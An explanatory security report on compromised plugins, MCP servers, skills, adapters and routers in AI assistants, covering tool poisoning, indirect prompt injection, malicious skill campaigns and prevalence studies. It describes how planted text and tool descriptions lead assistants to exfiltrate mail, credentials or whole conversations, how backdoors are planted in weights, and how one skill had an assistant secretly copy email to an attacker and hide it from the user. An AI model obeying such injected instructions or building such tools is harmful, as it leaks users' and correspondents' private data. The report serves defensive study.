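# Compromised Plugins and Models in AI Assistants: Data Theft and False Outputs

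## The parts of an integrated assistant and where an attacker can sit

An integrated assistant is a language model connected to plugins, stored data and accounts so that it can fetch information and act for a user. People use such assistants to search their mail, write and run code, and book travel. A plugin is any third-party add-on that gives an assistant new data or abilities. The company that runs the assistant often rents its model from another company or downloads a published one, and requests may pass through other services before reaching the model. The user therefore relies on several parties, most of which they have probably never heard of. An attacker who controls one part can steal private data or put false information into answers the user has learned to trust.

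How easily an attacker can steal data or falsify outputs depends on what passes through the part they have compromised. This is easiest to see in an assistant that is working normally.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a travel assistant can search and send the user's email, remembers past chats, and has a flight-search plugin written by an outside developer. (The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also uses a travel planner as its example.) The user asks for a flight to a conference in Lisbon and says the dates are in an email from a colleague, Priya.

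The model in an integrated assistant can only produce text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the launch post for an early plugin system, explains that this text can contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. That process is the host, the application that runs the assistant, passes messages between the model and plugins, and executes the actions specified in the model's text.

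Before the user types anything, the host has to find out what the plugins can do. The usual way is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a plugin can offer its functions to any compatible host. A plugin built this way is called an MCP server, whether it runs on a distant machine or on the user's own laptop. The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) describes how the host requests a list of tools from each server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool takes. The host then merges the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. The flight plugin's entry might contain a function named search_flights, a two-sentence description, and inputs for origin, destination and dates.

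According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, tool definitions for its models go into the system message, the block of standing instructions that comes with the model's input. This puts the outside developer's words beside those of the company that built the assistant, which is the starting point for many attacks.

When the user's message arrives, the host puts together the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. In the travel assistant, this contains the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, some notes from memory (the user likes aisle seats, travels with a seven-year-old, and has a passport that expires in August) and the new message. The model receives all of this before the flight plugin receives anything.

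The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request for the host to run a named function with given arguments. Here, the call is for an email search for Priya's name. The host runs the search and adds the email to the context, including details unrelated to the dates, such as the hotel, the budget and a complaint about a client. The model then uses the dates to write a second tool call, to search_flights, with London, Lisbon, 11 May and 15 May as the arguments.

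The host could stop here and show the user what it is about to send. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends this to guard against accidental or malicious data leaks, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. But the protocol's maintainers concede that it cannot itself enforce its principles of consent and privacy, and the NSA found that some implementations have no way to record approvals.

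If nobody objects, the host sends the call. The plugin gets the function's name, the four arguments and a little technical data about the protocol version and the application making the call. It does not get the email, the memory or the conversation. This is deliberate, because one design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers.

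The plugin returns a list of flights, and the host adds it to the context. If the plugin has declared a format for its results, the host can check that they match it. This check can confirm that a fare is a number, but not that the airline charges that fare.

Finally, the host calls the model again. In OpenAI's worked example, it resends the tool definitions and the original question, along with the tool call and its result. The model then writes either an answer or another tool call, and the loop can repeat as many times as the task needs. The user reads a short paragraph recommending the 9:40 departure and may see none of the steps behind it.

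### What each position gives an attacker

A malicious flight plugin can learn more than the destination and dates that any travel website would learn, because its author writes the schema and so decides which fields the model will try to fill. A field for the traveller's passport number would not look out of place in a travel tool. The plugin's author also controls the results it returns. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that places an order correctly, with the user's authority and the right arguments. The corrupted tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation, and the assistant continues as if the order had gone through. The paper treats this as a separate failure from tricking the model, since the model made no error.

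The narrow view also holds only for what travels through the protocol. A plugin is a program, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MCP server may run on the user's own machine with the user's level of access. Such a server can open files directly, without this appearing in any message to or from the model.

Another kind of plugin, the skill, is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an assistant loads to perform a task such as filling in a PDF form or filing expenses the way a particular firm wants. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt at startup. The assistant loads the full instructions when the model judges the skill relevant, and further files only as the task requires them. Unlike an MCP server, which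 provides functions to call, a skill provides instructions to follow, so an attacker who writes one doesn't need to disguise instructions as something else. Anthropic's post warns that a malicious skill may direct the model to send data out.

The second position is the model itself. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, often many billions of numbers set during training. Whoever trains or retrains the model chooses those numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. An attacker who controls the training can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. For the travel assistant, the trigger might be the name of an airline.

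An attacker can alter a model from a reputable laboratory by supplying a malicious adapter, without replacing the whole model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for some purpose, and people, including hobbyists, often share adapters separately. In the common low-rank method, the original table of weights W stays as it is and training produces two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows deep, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many, but adding BA can shift every entry in W.

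A compromised model receives everything in the context, including the memory, Priya's complaint about the client, and the results from every plugin. But its weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection, although some model file formats can carry ordinary malicious code, which is a separate problem. The model outputs text, so stolen data can leave only if the host executes a tool call that carries it or the user acts on the answer, for example by following a link. An attacker who planted a backdoor and then lost touch with the system may never learn whether it worked. Falsifying answers is much easier from this position, since the model writes them.

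A further service, such as an API router, may sit between the host and the model and pass requests on to one or more model providers. This is the most convenient of the three positions for an attacker, who can copy the full context on every round without involving the model and can rewrite a reply, including any tool call in it, before the host acts on it.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can alter |
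|---|---|---|
| The flight-search plugin | The arguments the host sends it; also local files, if it runs on the user's machine without confinement | Its own description, schema and results, and through these the model's context |
| The model's weights or an adapter | Nothing directly; the model receives the full context, but data must leave through a tool call or an answer | Every answer and every tool call |
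| A service between host and model | Every request and reply in full | The context on its way in, and answers and tool calls on their way out |
| Only the text of a web page or email | Nothing directly | That text, if the assistant happens to fetch it |

### The attacker who only plants text

The last row of the table describes a weaker attacker, the one much of the research assumes. Prompt injection means placing text in what a model reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never talks to the assistant but leaves instructions in a web page, document or email for it to fetch. This works because the model takes in data and instructions as one stream of text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*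 (Chu, 2026) describes the same weakness as an inverted order of authority. Developer, operator and user should all outrank tool results, yet most assistants in practice treat those results as trustworthy.

In the travel example, this attacker sends the user a hotel newsletter with a hidden paragraph addressed to the assistant. The email connection, flight plugin and model are all uncompromised. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) studies MCP servers that expose assistants to this kind of attack. Its attacker may publish content, post through a legitimate account or influence a file that a tool later retrieves, but cannot modify the server, the host's client software or the model's weights. The study excludes malicious servers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents, also distinguishes attackers who supply content from those who publish a malicious plugin or poison a model.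 The distinction matters for defence because being careful about what one installs does not stop the newsletter attack, and a rule that treats retrieved web pages with suspicion may not stop an attack through a plugin's description, which the host has already placed among its trusted instructions.

A malicious plugin can also use prompt injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a malicious component needs no access to email or files itself if it can get the shared model to use other tools that do have access. The flight plugin, for example, cannot read the user's mail, but the model can use another tool to fetch it. Prompt injection through a tool's description is called tool poisoning. It has an advantage over injection through the newsletter because the description is typically in the context from the first message of every conversation,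 while somebody must first retrieve the newsletter.

The NSA guidance describes a demonstration of this. Researchers connected an assistant to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own, whose tool descriptions induced the assistant to hand over WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The two servers never communicated. The malicious server also showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. Nothing in the Model Context Protocol prevents this replacement, because the protocol is meant to let descriptions change. According to its documentation, the host refreshes its tool list as soon as a server announces new tools, so that ongoing conversations get the update.

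So the isolation that the protocol's designers promise is partial. It keeps the servers apart as programs, but their text still enters one context, where the same model processes it and can call on all the servers.

A plugin's author can therefore attack through the plugin's code or through its text. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, counts these as separate attacks even when one package delivers both, because the first depends on a machine executing code and the second on the model following instructions. Chu offers a proof that a defence at one layer has no power against an attack at another. If a check looks only at the weights, for example, and the attack exists only in a tool description, the check gets the same input either way, so it can't detect the attack. This is correct, almost by definition, but real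 attacks tend to cross layers. A poisoned description in the flight plugin must eventually produce a strange request to the mailbox, which a monitor that watches tool calls might catch.

### Two kinds of harm

Security engineers usually classify harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, classifies the tools' behaviour the same way. Availability, meaning whether the system works at all, matters less here because an assistant that has stopped working does not leak data or mislead anyone.

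Confidentiality fails when private data reaches someone not entitled to it, as when the flight plugin obtains the passport number or the contents of Priya's email. Security engineers use the term "exfiltration" for sending such data out of a system.

Integrity fails when an attacker makes the assistant's answer false. The plugin might leave out a cheaper airline, invent a strike at Lisbon airport, or confirm a booking that nobody made. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers could manipulate the model as a layer between people and information. They expected users to accept the manipulated output because models write with authority and seem impartial. They thought the danger was greatest where users would struggle to check the output, as with a long document or a text in a foreign language. In an assistant that can act, a false result also spreads without further action by the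 attacker, as when the model books a hotel and writes to Priya because of a flight that does not exist.

Stolen data can make a false output more convincing. Suppose a plugin has learned the user's real flight number, their child's name and the date of their conference. A message saying that the 9:40 to Lisbon is cancelled, that two seats together remain on the next flight and that the airline needs a card number to hold them could then fool even a careful person. Greshake and colleagues noted that a model can write convincing personal scams if it knows enough about the target, and that it may learn this during the chat itself. A false answer can also lead to further theft by getting the user to type in a password that no plugin could have reached. Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations on Bing's chatbot and on test applications built on GPT-4 show that these things can happen, but don't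 measure how often they succeed with real users.

### From planted web pages to skills

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, with the travel companies Expedia and KAYAK among the first to build them. The design already put documentation for each enabled plugin into the prompt, which is the feature that matters most here. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection or misuse the information sent to them. Iqbal and colleagues used the system as a case study, starting from the premise that nobody should implicitly trust a plugin by an outside developer.

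The first working data theft to get wide notice needed no malicious plugin, only two plugins that worked as their makers intended. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes the demonstration, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The WebPilot plugin fetched a web page that contained planted instructions. The model followed them, using a second plugin, Zapier, to retrieve the user's latest email and then WebPilot again to send the contents to a web address.

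Li and colleagues compare ChatGPT plugins with the later MCP and skills, and find plugins more secure in nearly every respect. Plugin code ran only on the provider's servers, each plugin could perform only the operations it had declared, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publication. Few developers or users adopted the system, and OpenAI closed it on 9 April 2024.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* followed in November 2024. It addressed the need to build a custom connection for every new data source, which meant that linking ten applications to twenty tools could take two hundred connections. A common standard removed that need, but also the gatekeeper. Anyone could publish a server, and users typically installed servers straight from source repositories, with no mandatory review.

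Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have adopted it, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Writing a skill takes no programming, which is much of its appeal but also makes malicious skills easier to write. Li and colleagues rate skills as the most exposed of the three systems, because instructions and executable scripts arrive in the same folder and a single approval at installation can grant lasting authority. They also note that part of the risk comes from the host, not the format. The same skill runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, on Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full local privileges in its coding tool Claude Code. Skills do not have to declare what they will access, so users cannot judge whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough. The large public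 marketplaces, which list hundreds of thousands of skills, do not require a security review before publication.

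## How malicious plugins get installed, and how many there are

An attacker can write a malicious plugin and publish it in a registry, a public catalogue from which users or assistants install plugins. Registries rarely prevent this, but the attacker still has to get someone to install the plugin. Some attackers imitate software that people already want. Others change a plugin after its review or take over an honest developer's account, which lets them reach even people who choose plugins carefully.

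### Lookalikes in an open registry

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its registry of skills. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign on ClawHub that it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw assistant to help audit all 2,857 skills then in the registry. SC Media reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign.

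The fake skills imitated finance, cryptocurrency, media and productivity tools, according to CyberInsider. The Hacker News (2026) quotes another researcher, Paul McCarty, on how the cryptocurrency skills worked. The attackers used the skill's text to persuade users to run a command, which led to the theft of exchange keys, wallet keys, browser passwords and credentials for remote computers. The attack required no flaw in the model or the host. Setup instructions for genuine software often include a command to paste in, so the request would have looked routine.

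Attackers could publish malicious packages with little effort. ClawHub let anyone upload by default, and the only requirement that VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* mentions is an account more than a week old on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Citing data from the security firm Antiy, the article also attributes 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, with 677 from one of them. An attacker can therefore publish hundreds of lookalikes and needs users to install only a few.

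### Harmless at review, malicious later

A review before publication cannot catch malicious code that the author adds later. The security firm Zenity found attackers adding code this way on skills.sh, a skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills, left the clones harmless at first, and later added code that stole credentials. A user who read one of the clones before that change would have found nothing wrong. One family of clones reached 1.7 million installs in total.

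An attacker may not even need to change the plugin's files. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill that offered to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against traces left on GitHub. The skill's file contained no malicious code. It sent the assistant to an outside web page for setup instructions, as a legitimate skill for a new tool might. The page appeared to be part of Google's product, but AIR owned it and could rewrite it at any time after the review.

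AIR got the skill into a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks that many people read as a sign of quality. It also bought an Instagram advertisement. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe and that, by AIR's count, the skill reached roughly 26,000 assistants, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR collected only the users' email addresses. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism about the 26,000 because the figure comes only from AIR, which was launching its own skill marketplace, but the weakness does not depend on that number. In September, Hoppe found the file still on GitHub, where anyone could read it and see that the dangerous part was somewhere else.

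Remote MCP servers have the same weakness to a greater degree. A server's operator can change what it returns without changing any file that a reviewer would see (Red Hat, 2026). A company that approves the server's address therefore has no way to approve in advance everything the server will return.

### Stolen accounts and surviving copies

A plugin from a developer the user knows can still be malicious if an attacker gains access to the developer's account. In a campaign that AIR named TrojanPony, an attacker stole one developer's GitHub access token, a string that lets software act for the account holder. According to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*, the attacker used it to add malicious files to 20 genuine repositories (project folders that hold code and its history). The publisher's name and past record would not have warned users about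 these files.

The stolen token accounts for only a small part of the campaign. AIR had counted 487 malicious public repositories by 26 November 2026, and 413 of them were copies of fake skills. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* traces these copies to a single GitHub account, which published "improved" versions of popular Claude Code skills in late July. The fakes worked like the originals, so a user who tried one would have been satisfied with it. They also contained a hidden Windows program that installed credential-stealing malware, in one case when the skill was installed and in another each time the assistant called the skill.

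The attacker had copied nine skills in all. Five of the fakes appeared among GitHub's trending projects with a combined 2,482 stars, and AIR thinks the attacker very probably bought the stars. One of the fakes went from 175 to 567 stars in a week.

The account has since disappeared from GitHub, but the 413 copies stayed online because closing it did not delete other accounts' copies. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) lists 125 copies of one fake skill, 85 of another and 67 of a third. One copy was still in the skills.sh catalogue on 29 November, three days after AIR documented the campaign, and its listing showed favourable verdicts from three security scanners. Copies also make it harder to tell where a plugin came from, since the account offering one may have no connection to the attacker.

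### Pinned versions that nobody checked

The standard protection against later changes is pinning, which ties an installation to one reviewed version. Most plugin developers store their code with a program called Git, which gives each saved version a hash, a long string computed from its contents. If anyone alters a file, the new version has a different hash. A marketplace can therefore review one version, record its hash, and have every user's assistant install that version.

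This works only if the assistant confirms that it received the version it asked for. AIR found that four widely used coding assistants did not, and named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that an attacker who owns a repository can exploit the flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot by giving a branch a name that looks like a hash, which some code-hosting sites allow. Git can then deliver the attacker's current code instead of the reviewed version, while the assistant's record still shows the approved hash. Google's Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

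Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach someone who had installed a reviewed plugin from a trusted marketplace months earlier and done nothing since.

To fix this, the assistant itself has to compare the hash of the plugin it received with the hash on record, because a marketplace has no access to what ends up on the user's machine. AIR reported the flaw to the four companies in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI repaired their assistants, but Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot by mid-September. Google retired Gemini CLI without repairing it and told users to move to a newer product. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its site forbids names that imitate hashes. AIR answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, so GitHub's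 rule reduces the risk to Copilot users but doesn't remove it.

AIR demonstrated Plugin4Shell with its own test attacks, which are weaker evidence of danger than an attack on real users. To show that the flaw matters in practice, the firm cites a separate investigation in which it found that 925 skills in active use, reaching 134,000 assistants, were no longer controlled by their original maintainers. It is unclear from Help Net Security's summary who took them over. If criminals did, many plugins already had owners who could exploit the flaw.

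OpenClaw had a similar gap. Until version 2026.4.8, it could install packages from ClawHub without enforcing any check that the files were intact, according to *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

### Assistants that recommend the malicious plugin

People increasingly ask an assistant to find a plugin for them, and the assistant can find a malicious one. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by Island, a company that makes a browser for businesses, describes how this happened with an operation called FakeGit. Its operators built about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. A user who followed the setup instructions ran a program called SmartLoader, which installed software that steals passwords and live login sessions.

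The repositories were fairly convincing. One copied the name of a collection with more than 67,000 stars and had 63 stars itself. Another came from an account that closely copied a real developer's profile, under a name that differed by one character. A third advertised 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but the download contained no Databricks software.

Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing "cinematic" prompts and explain how to install it. The assistant searched the web and found one genuine skill and one from FakeGit. It recommended the genuine one but offered the other as an alternative, and repeated the attacker's instructions to download a program and click past the Windows security warning. In other runs it looked more closely at the same repository and refused to recommend it. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, both put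 a malicious repository first.

The attacker controlled no part of the assistant when the user asked the question. They had only planted text, which is the weakest position described in the previous section. The assistant then passed the attacker's instructions to the user, and following those instructions would give the attacker a much stronger position. The user also trusted the assistant more than an unknown page on GitHub.

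Island's tests show that this can happen, but the firm does not say how often. It published only a few examples, and both prompts asked for something free and quite specific, which may have pushed the searches towards obscure repositories. Island argues that at the campaign's scale even an occasional mistake lets malware through. That seems right, although the number of people affected would also depend on how many run the program.

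Registries made the fakes easier to find. Island counted more than 600 listings for FakeGit's skills and MCP servers across registries including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Some listings copied the attacker's entire project page, including the download link. An assistant that finds the same plugin on GitHub and in two registries might treat this as independent confirmation, even though all three pages repeat one author's text.

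The security firm Straiker had also reported fake MCP servers carrying SmartLoader earlier in the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). Netskope, another security company, separately found SmartLoader in cloned repositories of AI tools, some of them under Claude's name. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that the cloners often changed only a subfolder or a link in the installation instructions, so the front page still looked authentic and credited the original author.

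### A measurement of 98,380 skills

These known campaigns show how attackers get in, but not how common malicious plugins are. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which build their catalogues by indexing public GitHub repositories.

They started with static analysis, inspecting each skill without running it. They defined 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that gathers passwords or text that tells the assistant to ignore its other instructions. A program searched the scripts for these patterns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 helped look for them in the written instructions, where an attacker can phrase the same order in many ways. This flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

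The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 skills several times in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys, with varied inputs and a 60-second limit, and recorded network traffic and file access. They found that 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending the fake passwords to an outside address or contacting a site not mentioned in their documentation.

Suspicious behaviour can be innocent. A password manager has to read passwords, and a tool for testing a company's defences has to behave somewhat like an attacker. Two of the researchers therefore examined each of the 762 skills independently, and they confirmed a skill as malicious only when both judged that it was at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection.

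Liu and colleagues identified 632 uses of malicious techniques in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in the main instruction file, which is written in prose, and 8.5% were in program code. The researchers found that 115 of the skills did things a reader could not have inferred from the public description. One skill was a copy of a genuine presentation tool with three added lines that had the assistant run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

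#### Two types of attacker

Liu and colleagues sort most of the 157 confirmed malicious skills into two types, Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers. The 110 Data Thieves fetch code from outside and run it. They were far more likely than the other skills to collect credentials and send them out. The 16 Agent Hijackers try to override the assistant's existing instructions. One told the assistant to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing email and not to mention this to the user. Another posed as a tool for making the assistant more truthful.

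Eight skills used both techniques, and the remaining 23 used neither. If the two techniques were independent, we would expect about 18 skills to use both. The paper concludes that the two types call for different detection methods, because a monitor that watches code will miss an attack that relies only on persuasion.

The practical advice is sound, but the statistics behind the division are weaker than they look, because the significance test treats the 157 skills as independent cases. One person or group published 85 of them (54.1%) from a single template, and the test counts these as 85 separate cases. At least 83 of the 85 used the technique that defines a Data Thief. Each imitated a different brand, across 15 industries, but all shared 26 identical lines, including assurances that the user's credentials would never leave the machine.

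A few skills fit neither type. One redirected all of Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server, which answered them using a different model. This put the plugin's author between the host and the model.

#### How reliable the checks were

Precision is the share of a checker's alarms that are correct. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their full procedure and at most 1.1% for a purely static scanner made by Cisco. The 1.1% figure assumes the scanner caught every malicious skill. Cisco's scanner raised alarms over ordinary content, such as example passwords in documentation and routine commands for clearing temporary files.

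The comparison exaggerates a real gap. The researchers measured their own precision on 300 skills, half of them malicious. A scanner that caught every malicious skill in such a set would have at least 50% precision even if it flagged everything, so the 1.1% must come from a collection in which malicious skills are rare. A checker that caught every malicious skill and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones would have 99.6% precision on the balanced set. On the full collection, it would flag about 390 harmless skills along with the 157 malicious ones, and its precision would be under 30%.

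The test was also easy. The authors took the malicious half from skills their procedure had already confirmed, and the harmless half from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. This excluded password managers and security tools, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The study's own stages offer a fairer comparison. Of the skills that static analysis flagged, 3.7% were malicious by the study's standard. Of those that also behaved suspiciously when run, 20.6% were malicious. Running the skills therefore ruled out many harmless ones, but two people still had to read the logs and code to identify the malicious skills among those left.

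#### Why 157 is a minimum

A skill that waits a week before stealing anything, or acts only on a company's production servers, will pass a 60-second test. To see how many such skills they might have missed, the researchers examined by hand a sample of 413 of the 4,130 flagged but unconfirmed skills. They judged that 93.2% contained triggers that the test had not set off, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that would have needed several sessions to appear.

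If 93.2% of the 4,130 are malicious, the total is about 4,000 skills, or 4% of the collection, roughly 25 times the headline figure. The authors do not draw this conclusion, and there is good reason for caution. Nobody saw these triggers activate, and legitimate software often contains code that behaves differently under certain conditions. Another 605 skills behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious, and the study describes most of them as harmless tools. That is hard to reconcile with a sample in which fewer than 5% were harmless. The 0.16% is best read as the share that two people could confirm as malicious from what they observed, and the number of further malicious skills is unknown.

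### Why estimates run from 0.16% to 12%

Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 11.9%, about 75 times the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher figure from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* counts at least 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHub's history.

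| Who counted | Where | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 skills, which misbehaved when run and which two reviewers confirmed | 0.16% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same collection | 4,287 skills that matched a suspicious pattern | 4.4% |
| Koi Security, as SC Media reports | ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 skills, judged malicious in an audit | 11.9% |
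| Bitdefender, as Unit 42 reports | OpenClaw skills, early February 2026 | Skills carrying malicious payloads, among those it analysed | About 17% |

The gap exists mainly because a few attackers published most of the malicious skills. Without the 335 skills that seemed to belong to ClawHavoc's main campaign, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the one actor who published 85 templated skills, the figure from Liu and colleagues would fall to 0.07%. Almost all of the difference between 12% and 0.16% therefore comes from whether a mass uploader was active in that registry at the time. No estimate will stay accurate for long, since one attacker with an automated script could change it within days.

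Still, about one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious when Koi checked, even if few people had made the malicious ones, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figures as the true ones.

The registries also differ. ClawHub was small, new and popular, so a few hundred uploads made up a large share of it. The two registries in the larger study included whatever was on GitHub, so even a substantial campaign would be a small share of their more than 98,000 entries. Koi audited ClawHub because the registry's rapid growth had raised suspicion, and investigators who look where something seems wrong tend to find more than those who collect everything.

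Definitions matter most for the highest estimates. An earlier study by Liu and a partly different team flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and Cisco's scanner rated 10.7% as critical. Neither figure is comparable to Koi's, because a risky pattern may be only a developer's careless mistake. Quoting 26.1% as the share of malicious skills would overstate what the later study could confirm by a factor of more than 150.

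Duplicate copies of a malicious skill raise the percentage of skills counted as malicious, as with the 413 copies in TrojanPony, which all derive from at most nine fakes. A registry that indexes GitHub automatically may also list a popular harmless skill many times, which lowers the percentage.

The number of malicious skills an audit finds depends on how many the registry has already removed, as well as on how many attackers uploaded. Antiy found 3,498 skills on ClawHub after its operators had taken many malicious ones out of view. Some malicious skills were still there. If all 1,184 had been removed by then, they would have made up about 25% of everything the registry had held, but a researcher who downloaded only the remaining skills would have found none.

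The estimates are also incomplete, because Liu and colleagues did not examine MCP servers, private collections or the skills that companies share internally. When they looked at the public registries again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

### Installs, repositories and people

These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious plugin, because people don't choose plugins at random. A registry where 0.1% of plugins are malicious could harm thousands of people if one of those plugins became popular, far more than a registry where 12% are malicious but hardly anyone installs them. Install counts seem to be a better measure, but they also have problems.

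The 1.7 million installs on skills.sh are the total for a family of cloned skills, and TechRadar says they do not represent unique users. One person may install several skills from the family, or the same skill on several machines, and an automated system may install a skill again each time it runs. Since the clones were harmless at first, some may also have been removed before the attackers added malicious code. Attackers who buy stars also have a reason to inflate install counts.

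Island measured more than 14 million downloads for FakeGit, in about 200 of its 7,600 repositories. That figure is far higher than the number of victims, because a download harms nobody until someone runs the file, and security researchers and automated scanners download malware too. It also includes downloads of fakes unrelated to assistants, such as a web-page parser (149,015 downloads) and a résumé reader (120,872). However, the true number of downloads is higher than Island's figure, because thousands of the repositories kept the malicious file in a place where GitHub publishes no download count.

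Repository counts are the weakest measure of how many people were affected. Infobae stresses that the 487 reported for TrojanPony are repositories, not infected computers. The total includes 51 repositories for a fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI and its automated copies, and three for fake AI applications, so it isn't an exact count of malicious plugins either. Bots made 50 of those copies in seven minutes, so the count can rise quickly without more people being affected.

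Counts of the people affected are rare and come from companies that can identify their own users. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Claude Code's extension for code editors appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors rely on. It gave the attacker a hidden way to connect to the user's computer. Cursor, which makes one of those editors, said the version was available to its users for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them, as Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports. That figure excludes people who used other companies' editors.

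Even an exact count of installations would leave out some of the people harmed. The email skill that Liu and colleagues found sent copies of messages to the attacker, so it exposed everyone who corresponded with the user, including people who had never installed an assistant.

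## How a malicious plugin takes private data

The travel assistant's plugin needs two cities and two dates to search for flights. Suppose its author also wants the user's passport number, Priya's email and the rest of the conversation. The author could add fields to the schema and let the model fill them in, or write a tool description that leads the model to fetch data from other plugins. If the plugin runs on the user's laptop, its code could read files there without involving the model. An attacker who can't get a plugin into the host could instead offer the user a browser extension that copies the conversation from the page.

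### Fields the plugin does not need

If the flight plugin's schema had an optional field for "trip details", the model could reasonably enter the conference, the hotel, the budget and the child's age. None of this would help find a flight to Lisbon, but the plugin's author would receive it in the same request as the dates.

For *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, Pearcy (2025), a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, wrote a tool that adds two numbers and gave it extra fields that the addition never used. In Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model entered the whole conversation so far into a field whose name referred to the conversation history, even though the tool's description didn't instruct it to. Other field names led the model to enter the system prompt, or the inputs and results of earlier calls to other plugins. The tool's code then sent the data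 to an outside address. In the travel assistant, the results of earlier calls would include Priya's email.

The Model Context Protocol keeps the conversation away from plugins, but it can't stop the model from copying the conversation into an argument it passes to a plugin. Pearcy's results varied between attempts, and the post gives no success rate. The model tested dates from early 2025.

Models tend to over-share in any case. *ToolMinimize* (2026) measured this on 20 realistic tasks with GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Llama model. Between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained at least one piece of sensitive data that the task didn't need. A privacy instruction helped, but even GPT-4o, which did best with it, still included unnecessary data in more than a third of its calls. Twenty tasks is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that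 all three models over-shared.

#### What ChatGPT's plugins could collect

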